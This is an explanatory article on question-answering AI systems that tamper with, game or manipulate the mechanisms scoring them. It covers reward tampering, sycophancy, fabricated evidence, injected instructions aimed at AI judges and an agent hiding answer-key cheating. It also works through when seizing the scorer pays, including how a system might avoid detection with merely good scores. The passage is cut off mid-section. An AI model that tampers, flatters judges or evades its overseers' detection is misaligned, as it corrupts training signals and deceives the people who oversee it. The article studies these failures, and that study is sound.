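# Question-answering systems that seize the mechanism scoring their answers

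## How a question-answering system's answers are scored

In artificial intelligence research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. It can have any level of ability, from a modest forecasting program to a machine far more capable than any person. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a system that engineers have sealed off from the outside world except for a single output channel for its answers. Much ordinary machine learning already takes the form of answering questions. An image classifier receives a picture as its question and returns a label, and a bank's model receives a loan file and returns a probability of default.

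Researchers expected question-answering systems, or oracles, to be safer than AI systems that act. An acting system might place orders, move money or run code for months in pursuit of a goal. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a question-answering system does not affect the world directly or plan far ahead. Someone has to read the answer and decide what to do about it. This expectation of safety still guides new designs. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio et al. (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which they liken to an oracle. It estimates the probability of an answer and has no persistent goals. A later paper on the same design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), aims for outputs that depend on the data and the model's prior assumptions but not on the answers'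 consequences.

A question-answering system that learns from rewards needs something to score its answers. This scorer may be a person, another AI system, a procedure for determining what happened, or a program that reads a number from a computer's memory. A scoring chain connects each answer to its effect on the system. The chain consists of evidence about the question, a verdict, a stored number and, in training, an update to the system. Every link exists in the same world as the answer, so the answer could in principle influence it.

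### One question, three scorers

The question "Will this company be bankrupt in a year?" needs a sharper definition of bankruptcy before anyone can score an answer to it. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company usually keeps control of its assets and may keep operating, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* page, so its customers might notice nothing. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as bankrupt if a named research database records a filing within 365 days of its annual report. A prediction market on the car dealer Carvana uses a looser rule. As worded on Struct's *Will Carvana announce bankruptcy before 2027?* page, an announcement is enough for "Yes" even if no filing follows, so the same company could count as bankrupt under one rule but not the other.

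Suppose the system answers "70 percent" with a paragraph of reasons, and a human judge grades the answer the same afternoon. The judge sees the forecast, the reasons and any documents they have time to look up. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) gives an example of such reasons. A language model, asked whether the airline company Frontier Group Holdings would file for bankruptcy before May 2026, cited a score of 0.38 on the Altman Z, an accounting index on which anything up to 1.8 signals distress. A judge can check that figure but can't yet know whether the forecast event will happen, and has no easy way to notice a fact the answer left out or to inspect the computation that produced the 70 percent. The grade therefore measures how good the answer looks on the evidence the judge has. The judge enters a mark, say 8 out of 10, and software stores it without the judge's reasons, so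 later steps receive only the 8.

Designers accept this because waiting can be worse. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to keep the climate healthy for a century, where nobody can hold back the reward that long. They describe a proposal called debate, in which two systems argue before a user and the more convincing one gets the reward, and they note that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct. An AI judge can take the human's place, but Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Future-as-Label* that such a judge re-evaluates the same information the forecaster had and can pass on its own biases.

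A resolution procedure consists of a rule and a source that together settle what the correct answer was, once the outcome can be known. In the training set-up of *Future-as-Label*, the forecaster is a language model that receives only news published up to a cutoff date. A separate, unchanging language model, the resolver, receives later news and decides whether the event took place. It never receives the forecast or the reasoning behind it, so persuasive writing cannot improve the forecaster's score. The resolver cannot observe events directly, however, and will miss any that no source reported. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, addresses this by instructing its resolver to decline whenever the evidence is missing, indirect or in conflict, and to count only events between two exact dates. Other procedures deliberately exclude later information. Kalshi, an exchange for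 contracts on future events, has contract terms under which revisions to the source's figures after expiration do not change the result.

The last and simplest scorer is a program that compares the forecast, now the number 0.7, with the outcome, which is a 1 or a 0. It writes the result to memory, where the training software reads it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, F is the true value of the thing in question, f is the value that an automatic system records from a source chosen in advance, and o is the oracle's output. The program computes the reward from f and o, without access to F or to how either number reached it. The training software reads only the score. If a fault changed the outcome from 0 to 1 before it reached the program, neither program would detect the error.

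### Why an honest forecast scores best

With a numerical forecast and a recorded outcome, the designer still has to choose a formula. Let p be the forecast and let y be 1 if the company goes bankrupt and 0 if it does not. One common choice is

score = 1 − (p − y)²

A forecast of exactly the right outcome earns 1 and a fully confident mistake earns 0. Suppose the system's own estimate is that bankruptcy has probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it earns 0.91 when the company fails and 0.51 when it survives, so it expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Other reports do worse:

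| Forecast | Score if bankrupt | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

A little algebra covers every case at once. The expected score of a forecast p is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.3 × [1 − p²] = 0.79 − (p − 0.7)²

The squared term is zero at p = 0.7, and any other p lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from 0.7. For a general estimate q, the expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest when the system reports p = q.

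Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it actually expects. The formula above is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines the Brier score as the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, with lower values better, and notes that always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Developers now use the Brier score to train language models. For example, *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards forecasting agents with the negative of the Brier score, which ranks forecasts in the same order as the formula above.

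Properness concerns the best possible forecast, and training may stop well short of it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different proper rules. On 965 questions kept out of training, the version trained on the Brier rule reached a Brier score of 0.1648, against 0.1653 for one trained on a logarithmic rule and 0.1861 for the untrained model. The logarithmic version was better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely. The first two scores are nearly equal, and the main comparison used a single training run per rule, so the ranking is only weak evidence. Still, the five rules produced different forecasters even though they share the same ideal answer.

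The algebra also assumes that the probability of bankruptcy stays at 0.7 whatever the forecast, and that y is what really happened. In practice, y is whatever a person or program recorded. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents settle 1,499 questions and paid an expert forecaster to check 100 of them by hand. The expert found four errors. Two were plain mistakes, one in each direction, and the other two were answers to questions the agents should have thrown out. The paper also reports that some agents tended to accept search-result snippets at face value, without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

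A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of the recorded outcome, so those forecasts are accurate about the world only as far as the record is correct. An error rate of a few percent usually does little harm when the true probability is near even odds, but it distorts forecasts of rare events more. If the record is wrong one time in twenty, regardless of the forecast, an event with a true probability of 0.7 has a 0.68 chance of being recorded as "yes", and 0.68 becomes the best forecast to report. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, only 128 of 40,475 annual reports, about 0.3 percent, preceded a bankruptcy within the year. If a resolver wrongly marked one healthy company in a hundred as bankrupt, the recorded rate would rise to about 1.3 percent, and a perfectly trained system would forecast bankruptcy at about four times its true rate.

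The observed score is the one the system receives, and the intended score is the one it would receive if the chain worked as its designers meant. If the system forecasts 0.9, the company files for bankruptcy, and a clerk enters "no", the observed score is 0.19 and the intended score is 0.99. The intended score is harder to define when a human judges the answer, because the designers have to say what a well-informed judge would have thought of it.

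### Scores in training and scores in use

During training, a score changes the system. In the comparison of scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues, the model produces eight answers to each question, the software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and an update makes the above-average answers more likely in future. Suppose the model gives only two forecasts of a company's failure, 0.6 and 0.8. If the company fails, they score 0.84 and 0.96, the average is 0.90, and the update favours 0.8 by 0.06. If it survives, they score 0.64 and 0.36, and the update favours 0.6 by 0.14. Over many questions on which seven companies in ten fail, the two effects cancel, as they should, because both forecasts are 0.1 away from the true rate. The score changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its later answers, and never appears in the model's input.

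After training, developers often freeze the system's parameters and stop giving it rewards. Everitt and colleagues argue in their paper on safety frameworks that one can still predict the system's behaviour by treating it *as if* it optimised its training reward, even though they call that reward "a kind of fiction" once no signal arrives. The prediction depends on an assumption about what the system retains from training. A system in use can also be given a scoring rule as text. An evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains a version of the Brier rule to the model and tells it to maximise its score, but this instruction doesn't update the model's parameters.

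Systems also differ in when they make their forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, the developers fixed every question and outcome before training began, so no forecast made in training could alter an outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on live events, so its agents make forecasts before the events happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes how these agents search for evidence on open questions and receive a reward after the answer is known.

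### Reading a causal influence diagram

Researchers draw such differences as causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows show what can affect what. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, apply one to question-answering systems. It has four nodes:

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it from | In the bankruptcy example |
|---|---|---|---|
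| Query | Chance | None | "Will this company be bankrupt in a year?" |
| Answer | Decision | Query | The forecast, 0.7 |
| World state | Chance | Answer | Whether the company goes bankrupt |
| Reward | Utility | Query, answer, world state | 1 − (p − y)² |

A rectangle marks a decision, which the system controls. An octagon or a diamond marks a utility, the quantity the system maximises, and rounded shapes mark everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first could change the second. A dotted arrow into a decision means only that the system has access to the first node's value when it decides. Leaving out an arrow is a claim that one node has no direct influence on the other.

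In the diagram, arrows lead from the answer to the reward by two routes. One is direct, because the scorer compares the forecast with the outcome. The other runs through the world state, because people read the answer and react. If a respected system predicts that a company will collapse within a week, investors may pull out, and that may make the prediction come true. An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it raises the score, not for its own sake. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues prove a test for whether a diagram allows one. The test first removes any dotted arrow that carries no useful information. If a path of arrows then leads from a node to the reward, control over that node could be worth having. The world state passes this test, and the system can influence it through its answer. They prove that such an incentive exists for some choice of probabilities,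 so a path identifies a possible incentive but does not prove that a particular system would gain.

When a question-answering system is trained on events that are already over, its answers can't change the events that determine its reward.

The diagram can be drawn in more or less detail. Its single arrow from world state to reward represents most of the scoring chain. Adding a node for the recorded outcome splits that arrow in two, so that the company's fate affects the record and the record affects the reward. The split shows where scoring assumes that the record is true, an assumption that may be false. The more detailed diagram can also include an arrow from the answer directly to the record, bypassing the company, which the four-node version cannot show.

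## What counts as seizing the scoring mechanism

An answer that changes the recorded outcome directly, rather than through the company, can raise the score without changing what happens to the company. Researchers call this reward tampering. Less formal writing often calls it wireheading, a word that first meant stimulating a brain's pleasure centre with an electrode. Almost every answer has some influence over its scorer, and designers want some of that influence, such as when a clear explanation changes a judge's mind. A usable definition therefore has to separate wanted from unwanted influence.

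### The conditions behind a score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) says a system tampers with its reward function if it influences the implemented function by causing a condition the designers assumed to fail. The implemented reward function is whatever computes the score, usually a computer program, while the intended reward function is the one that would encourage the task the designers have in mind. Designers assume, often without saying so, that certain conditions hold and that under those conditions the implemented function matches the intended one or eventually will.

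In the paper's notation, S is the state of the world at a given time, Θ is the reward function in force at that time, and Θ* is the intended one:

observed score = R(S; Θ)

intended score = R(S; Θ*)

The conditions are a set of permitted combinations of states and actions. The paper's example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. Passing a square that represents the user corrects the numbers, and standing on a number's own square flips it. The conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the number squares. An agent that simply maximises its score breaks these conditions, sets both numbers to +1, and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

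An agent that only walked around the user would also be tampering, even though the reward function would stay the same, because the designers were relying on the user to correct it. In the bankruptcy example, a system that talked a clerk out of fixing a mistaken entry would be doing the same thing. A change in the reward function doesn't prove tampering, since the user's correction also changes it.

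The definition is unclear wherever its conditions are, and designers rarely write them all down. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world that stores feedback in the positions of movable blocks, so an agent can corrupt its score by pushing them. They can measure corruption exactly, as the difference between the value written and the value later read, but they admit that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the mechanism working. An agent exploring at random might knock a block out of place and produce the same measured gap as an agent that tampers.

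### Changing the rule, its training or its evidence

Reward function tampering in the narrow sense changes the rule that turns information into a score. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and receives the firm's net profit as its reward. Many of the assets are hard to value, and the AI makes subtle changes to the function that computes profit. The owners might discover the error only when they sold assets they had valued at $1 million and received $10. Overwriting the program's output also counts. A system that replaced a stored score of 0.19 with 1.00 would leave the formula unchanged, but the difference between changing the function and changing its output doesn't matter if the system receives the same score either way.

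Many scorers learn their rule from people. One example is a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings how to rate answers. Feedback tampering means influencing the ratings or corrections from which such a scorer learns. Everitt and colleagues classify it as a form of reward function tampering because it changes the scorer's rule, though nobody has to touch the scorer's code. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn behaviour that makes the user more willing to give high ratings, or that simplifies the user's preferences.

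Input tampering falsifies the information the scoring rule receives without changing the rule. A scorer relies on a relationship between the facts that matter and the data that reach it. That relationship may vary a little, as when a robot turns its head and its camera points somewhere else, but input tampering pushes it outside the range the designers intended. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts the pictures as diamonds.

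The definition needs its reference to the facts relevant to the task. Putting a photograph in front of a camera changes the camera's relationship to the diamonds but not to the world as a whole, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

### Where the scorer begins and ends

The number squares in the grid are ordinary squares until someone labels them a reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that, without such labels, a description of an environment and its rewards isn't enough to establish whether an agent has tampered. The kind of tampering also depends on the label, for example when an answer induces a clerk to enter "yes" for a company that never filed for bankruptcy.

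| What the designers label the scorer | What happened to it | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The program that applies the formula | It received a false outcome | Input tampering |
| The whole resolution procedure, including the clerk | Its way of turning filings into outcomes changed | Reward function tampering |
| A reward model that learns from the clerk's entries | It learned from a false example | Feedback tampering |

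In every row, the act is an attack on the scoring chain, so people can disagree about the label and still agree that something went wrong. The boundary is sometimes blurred. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen. This mostly affects the screen, but if the user then overlooks part of a satisfaction survey, it also affects the feedback.

Whether an AI has seized its scoring mechanism can depend on what its designers wanted. In *wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI whose reward depends on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like tampering. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers wanted the button pressed so that the inspector would leave, then the same software behaving the same way has done what its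 developers wanted. This argument has limits in forecasting, because an exchange may want forecasts of the official record, mistakes included, and still rely on forecasters not to interfere with that record.

Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* adds a consideration of scale, using the example of an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. If the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it has manipulated what Armstrong calls a narrow measurement channel without changing the atmosphere. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is dreadful, but the pressure has really risen, so the AI hasn't merely taken over the instruments. The domes could also grow and merge until one covered the planet, and there is no obvious size at which building them would stop counting as manipulating the measurement.

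The dome example has a parallel in bankruptcy forecasting. Suppose a forecast frightens a creditor into filing a petition against a healthy company, and a court later dismisses the petition. The filing is real, so a database of filings is correct to list it. The forecast changed the fact being measured if the designers cared about filings, but manipulated a narrow sign of that fact if they cared about whether the company could pay its debts.

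### Gaming and flattery

Kumar and colleagues separate two assumptions that ordinary reinforcement learning makes together. Feedback is accurate if the score the designers specify reflects what they want, and it is secure if that score reaches the system unaltered. Gaming exploits inaccuracy already present in the scorer, whereas tampering makes the feedback insecure. In their example, a hypothetical AI economist has a reward that combines figures such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. It games the reward if it sacrifices something important that the reward omits, and tampers if it influences the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while just as many people are out of work.

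Under the definition, a system is gaming if it benefits from a condition that was never true, and tampering if it makes a true condition false.

The literature doesn't use "gaming" and "tampering" consistently. DeepMind (2020) describes specification gaming as exploiting a loophole in the specification at the expense of the intended outcome, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the term to any undesired action that scores highly, which would include tampering. Even the 2021 paper distinguishes gaming from reward tampering in its introduction but later calls input tampering a kind of gaming. It is clearer to use "input tampering" for falsifying the scorer's evidence and "gaming" for exploits that leave that evidence intact.

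Newer classifications draw the boundary elsewhere. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined 92,761 records from eleven public datasets of such behaviour, most of it by language models working on tests and coding tasks. They reserve "reward tampering" for direct changes to the mechanism that computes the reward or checks the work. Applying the 2021 definition to the same behaviours gives different results:

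| Behaviour | Label in *RH-Detect* | Under the 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the checking function with one that always passes | Reward tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Changing the tests | Evaluation gaming | Reward function tampering, if the tests are part of the scorer |
| Altering the test runner or its time limit | Environment exploitation | Tampering, of a kind that depends on the label |
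| Writing in the expected outputs without solving the task | Evaluation gaming | Gaming |

The count of "reward tampering" under the newer labels can therefore be low even when there is a good deal of tampering in the older sense. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, group test rewriting with reward tampering as attacks on the environment where scoring takes place, and treat manipulation of a judge separately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from badly constrained environments but calls that boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints specify a task jointly.

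Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, usually counts as gaming. Quan and colleagues define it as agreeing with a user's stated opinion regardless of the facts. If a judge has said that the airline will surely fail, an answer of 95 percent may earn a better mark than the 70 percent the evidence supports. The answer exploits a bias the judge already had. Flattery can turn into feedback tampering when it goes on long enough to change how the judge rates answers. A user who comes to expect agreement will rate later answers by that standard, and a reward model trained on those ratings will learn it.

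### Answers that change the outcome

A forecast of collapse that comes true because it scares investors away is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The company does fail, and the clerk and the program then record and score the outcome correctly, as the designers intended. Researchers use the term performative prediction for any prediction that affects its own outcome, whether or not it makes itself true.

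Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. The squared-error score from the bankruptcy example gives these results:

| Forecast of death | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected score |
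|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.42 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.87 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.58 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.35 |

The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, which is just low enough that patients don't get the care, and it leads to the most deaths. No forecast is accurate here, because the risk falls to 20 percent if the forecast is above 70 percent and stays at 90 percent otherwise. Nobody has falsified a death certificate or altered the formula, so better security around the records would not prevent these deaths.

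### Hard cases

A false answer written to persuade the grader is gaming if only the answer itself is false. Designers expect some answers to be wrong and rely on the grader to catch them, so a wrong answer in confident prose is within the range of inputs they planned for. Fabricated evidence is outside that range. Suppose the answer quotes a court filing that doesn't exist, and the grader can't check the quotation and treats it as a record of the world. The grader's information is now false in a way the designers assumed it would not be, so the answer has tampered with the input. A threat would go further, by changing how the grader decides. Armstrong counts threatening the people who set the reward as a clear case of wireheading.

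*An answer that makes its own prediction come true* isn't tampering, because the reward function still does what the designers built it to do, which is give a high score to a forecast that matches the outcome. The designers assumed that forecasts wouldn't affect the outcome, and that assumption has failed, but it was an assumption about the company. It does count as tampering if the forecast affects only the record, or only a narrow sign of the outcome like the dismissed petition.

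*Reading the answer key without changing it.* A system that copies answers from the key is cheating but not tampering, because reading a file doesn't influence the reward function or falsify its input. The scorer rightly marks the answers correct, but the score no longer measures ability, which is a serious failure of the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts the use of cached answers as reward hacking, the broad term for raising a measured score without achieving the intended result. Tampering can follow if the system hides what it did. In one *RH-Detect* example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the solution from a file and then fabricates a series of plausible guesses. If a judge grades the guesses as evidence of reasoning, the agent has falsified the judge's evidence.

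An answer's text can cause the grading program to misread it. If the program takes the last number in an answer as the forecast, a system might write several numbers and put the highest-scoring one last. This is gaming, because the program does what its code specifies. Text that exploits a bug to run new code and set the score is reward function tampering. Everitt and colleagues give a partly real parallel in some versions of a Super Mario game, where particular sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code.

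Attacks on AI judges are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe how an answer can contain injected instructions or formatting that triggers approval whatever its quality. Tampering is the better label, because the designers assumed that the judge would follow their grading instructions and treat the answer only as the thing to grade, and an injected instruction makes that assumption fail for that answer. Someone who counts only the judge's parameters as the scorer could reasonably call this gaming, since the parameters haven't changed.

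*A truthful argument that the question should be reworded* needn't be tampering, even if the designers accept it and change the scoring rule as a result. In the grid, the user's correction changes the reward function by a route the designers intended, and most designers would want to hear that "bankrupt" could mean either an announcement or a filing. The argument is acceptable if the reasons are true, the designers make the decision, and the system hasn't yet submitted its forecast. The last condition matters because designers usually assume that the question stays fixed once a forecast is in. A system that found fault with the wording only after a losing forecast would be pressing the designers to drop that assumption, even if every fault was real.

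An answer that improves the judge's understanding isn't tampering, even if it influences the scorer a great deal, because it brings the observed score closer to the intended one. Designers who ask for reasons along with a forecast are asking for this kind of influence. But improving the judge's knowledge doesn't excuse every way of doing it. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about agents that have a reason to obtain better information from their users. They say this is often desirable, but such an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn their preferences.

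### Informing a judge and manipulating one

These verdicts depend on whether an answer informs or manipulates, and researchers have proposed several tests for this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that often works covertly and bypasses deliberate thought. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four things to examine: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, how covert the influence is, and whether the influence does harm.

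Covertness is the easiest of these to apply, but it misses threats, which are open and still take over the judge's decision. It can also wrongly flag a good technical explanation, which may change the judge's mind in ways the judge couldn't describe. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Intent is no easier to use as a test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* describes a way to attribute intent to a system without supposing that it thinks like a person, which is to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. But training on scores could also favour misleading answers without any planning by the system, and the 2021 definition of tampering requires only that the system's influence made a condition fail.

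The most difficult case is an answer that states only true facts but leaves out an important one. Suppose an answer forecasts that an airline will fail and cites its weak accounts and a large debt due in March. Both facts would pass any check, but the answer omits that the lender has already agreed to extend the loan. A judge who gives the answer 9 out of 10 might have given it 5 if they had known about the extension. However, every answer leaves something out, so the omission alone doesn't prove manipulation.

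A more promising test compares the judge's actual mark with the mark they would have given with all the relevant facts and enough time to consider them. An answer informs the judge if it brings the actual mark closer to that informed mark, and manipulates the judge if it moves it further away. The test catches the missing loan extension, but it also catches honest mistakes, and it requires someone to decide which facts are relevant.

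It is unclear whether a system has seized the scoring mechanism when its answers change the judge's standards. Over several months, a system's answers might convince a judge that short, confident forecasts are more useful than long, hedged ones, and its marks would rise. The judge may have learned something about forecasting or may have been worn down, and a better-informed version of the judge could have either standard. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward for their imagined assistant by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. Applying that definition to the judge would require already knowing which of the system's answers were manipulation.

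## The argument that controlling the score can beat answering well

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on how to control and use an oracle, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warned that an oracle motivated by rewards from people would come to see seizing the source of those rewards as the most effective way to get them. The warning depends on a comparison. Good answers earn rewards too, so an oracle has a reason to seize their source only if that pays better. It pays better if four premises hold:

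1. The system picks its outputs for the observed score it expects from them.
2. Honest answering leaves some of the available score unclaimed.
3. Some output that the system can produce would reach the scorer and change the score.
4. An attempt costs less, on average, than it gains.

The argument can hold even if the system has no malice and makes no mistake in its reasoning. Greater ability makes the conclusion more likely, because a more capable system is better at finding an output that gives it control of the score. But all four premises have to hold for the same system at the same time, and each can fail.

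### How likely an attempt must be to succeed

The forecaster that honestly reports a 0.7 chance of bankruptcy expects a score of 0.79, which is 0.21 below the maximum because the outcome is uncertain. If the system controlled the record, it could forecast a probability of 1, enter "yes" as the outcome, and score 1.

Suppose an attempt to seize the scorer scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its expected score is then s, the chance that it succeeds. For a single question, the attempt beats answering honestly only if s is above 0.79, and few schemes for corrupting a database are that reliable.

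The result changes if one success fixes many scores. Suppose the system expects 1,000 similar questions, success sets all 1,000 scores to 1, and failure costs it only the score on the question where it made the attempt:

honest answers: 1,000 × 0.79 = 790

successful attempt: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

failed attempt: 0 + 999 × 0.79 = 789.21

The attempt is worthwhile if s × 1,000 + (1 − s) × 789.21 is more than 790, which happens when s exceeds 0.79 / 210.79, or about 0.4 percent. A scheme that fails 99 times in 100 would still pay. For an honest score of h per question and n questions, the threshold is

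s > h / (n(1 − h) + h)

| Honest score per question | 1 question | 10 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 79% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.997 | 99.7% | 97% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system whose honest answers already score perfectly, such as one that reliably solves arithmetic problems, has nothing to gain from seizing the scoring mechanism, because its chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. This is the case in the bottom row. The row for 0.997 shows the score a forecaster expects from honest answers about companies that each have a 0.3 percent chance of bankruptcy, roughly the rate in the collection of annual reports described earlier. Most of those forecasts are easy, so seizing the mechanism could add little to the score.

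For uncertain events, no scoring formula that strictly favours honest forecasts can close the gap between answering well and controlling the score. Under any such formula, a forecaster who learns the outcome in advance and reports it scores better, on average, than one who can only report 70 percent. A system that controlled the record of outcomes would gain that difference. A human judge can avoid the problem by giving a well-reasoned 70 percent full marks, but human judging has other weaknesses.

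The length of an episode, the period over which the system's scores are added up, matters more than the formula. If each episode is one question, the 999 later scores don't count and the threshold returns to 79 percent, even if a successful attempt would have controlled them all. A system that values each score at 90 percent of the one before it has a threshold of 27 percent, the same as a system facing ten questions. Even in a one-question episode, a system that had found an exploit with a 95 percent chance of working would gain from using it.

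Penalizing failed attempts also raises the threshold, the chance of success above which an attempt beats answering honestly. If failure scores −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 79 to 98 percent for one question, but only from 0.4 to about 5 percent for 1,000. Deterring an attempt with an even chance of success over 1,000 questions would take a penalty of about 209 points, while an honest answer earns less than one. Switching the system off after a failed attempt works better, because the system then loses all 1,000 scores and the threshold returns to 79 percent.

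But a penalty applies only if someone notices the failed attempt. Suppose an answer contains an honest forecast plus a line of text designed to confuse the grading program, and the program ignores the line. The system still gets its 0.79, so the attempt didn't lower its score, and any chance of success would have justified it. A penalty also reaches the system through the scoring chain, so it has no effect on a system that already controls the stored number.

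Designers can also limit how much a system gains by seizing the scorer. If they notice a suspicious run of perfect scores after 50 questions and restore the scorer, the chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile rises from 0.4 to 7 percent. A system that foresaw this might give itself good scores instead of perfect ones to avoid suspicion.

### What a diagram can rule out

Designers rarely know an attempt's chance of success. A causal influence diagram asks less of them, since they need to know only what can affect what. In their paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to intervene on a node if its best expected score with control over that node is strictly higher than its best without it. In symbols, with π for the system's policy, c for a way of setting the node and V for expected score:

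max V(π, c) over π and c > max V(π) over π

For the recorded outcome in the bankruptcy example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.79. The difference, 0.21, is the most the system should pay an imaginary wizard for control of the record. Everitt and colleagues take this comparison from earlier work on decision analysis.

Under the path test described earlier, such an incentive is possible only at nodes with a path to the reward, but the test doesn't require the system to be able to influence those nodes. Everitt and colleagues add that requirement in their later paper on reward tampering, where causing an event is an instrumental goal only if the system can cause it and the event then raises the observed score. The node therefore has to lie on a path from one of the system's decisions to a reward.

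Adding a node for the recorded outcome, and another for the profit of whoever reads the forecast, gives these results for a single question:

| Node | Does a path lead to the reward? | Can the answer affect it? | Possible instrumental goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Yes | No, it comes first | No |
| The company's fate | Yes | Yes, if people act on the answer | Yes |
| The recorded outcome | Yes | Yes, through the company or directly | Yes |
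| The reader's profit | No | Yes | No |

The question's row is less reassuring when the system answers a series of questions. The system would score better on easier questions, and although it can't choose the present one, its answer may influence what people ask later. The row for the reader's profit shows how a diagram can rule out an incentive. The forecast may make the reader rich or poor, but if profit affects neither the record nor the score, the system gains nothing by influencing it.

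A path still doesn't prove that an incentive exists. A system that already scores perfectly has the same diagram as the bankruptcy forecaster but nothing to gain from controlling the record. Everitt and colleagues accept that their criterion can overestimate incentives for this reason. They also point to a related theorem that, if adapted, would show that almost every choice of probabilities creates an incentive wherever the arrows allow one. Those incentives could be tiny, because the definition counts a gain of 0.0001 the same as a gain of 0.21.

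A conclusion that no incentive exists is reliable only if the diagram behind it is accurate. If the designers left out an arrow because nobody had thought of a bug in the grading program, the diagram will show no incentive to tamper even if the system can use the bug. The analysis also assumes a perfectly rational system, so it covers only deliberate tampering. A system with no incentive to change the record could still corrupt it by mistake.

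The objection that an oracle only produces answers, and so cannot reach the scorer, is a good one for some oracles. If the grading program accepts only a probability with two decimal places, the oracle has 101 possible outputs, which leaves very little room for an exploit. A paragraph of reasons leaves far more room, and designers ask for one so that people will read it and be influenced by it. Even a probability alone can influence investors who see it. One proposal, the counterfactual oracle, therefore scores only answers that nobody reads.

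### A predictor that controls its own observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents with unlimited access to their scoring. The agents are idealised planners modelled on AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reinforcement learner that no computer could run exactly. An imagined device called a delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The box runs that program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing.

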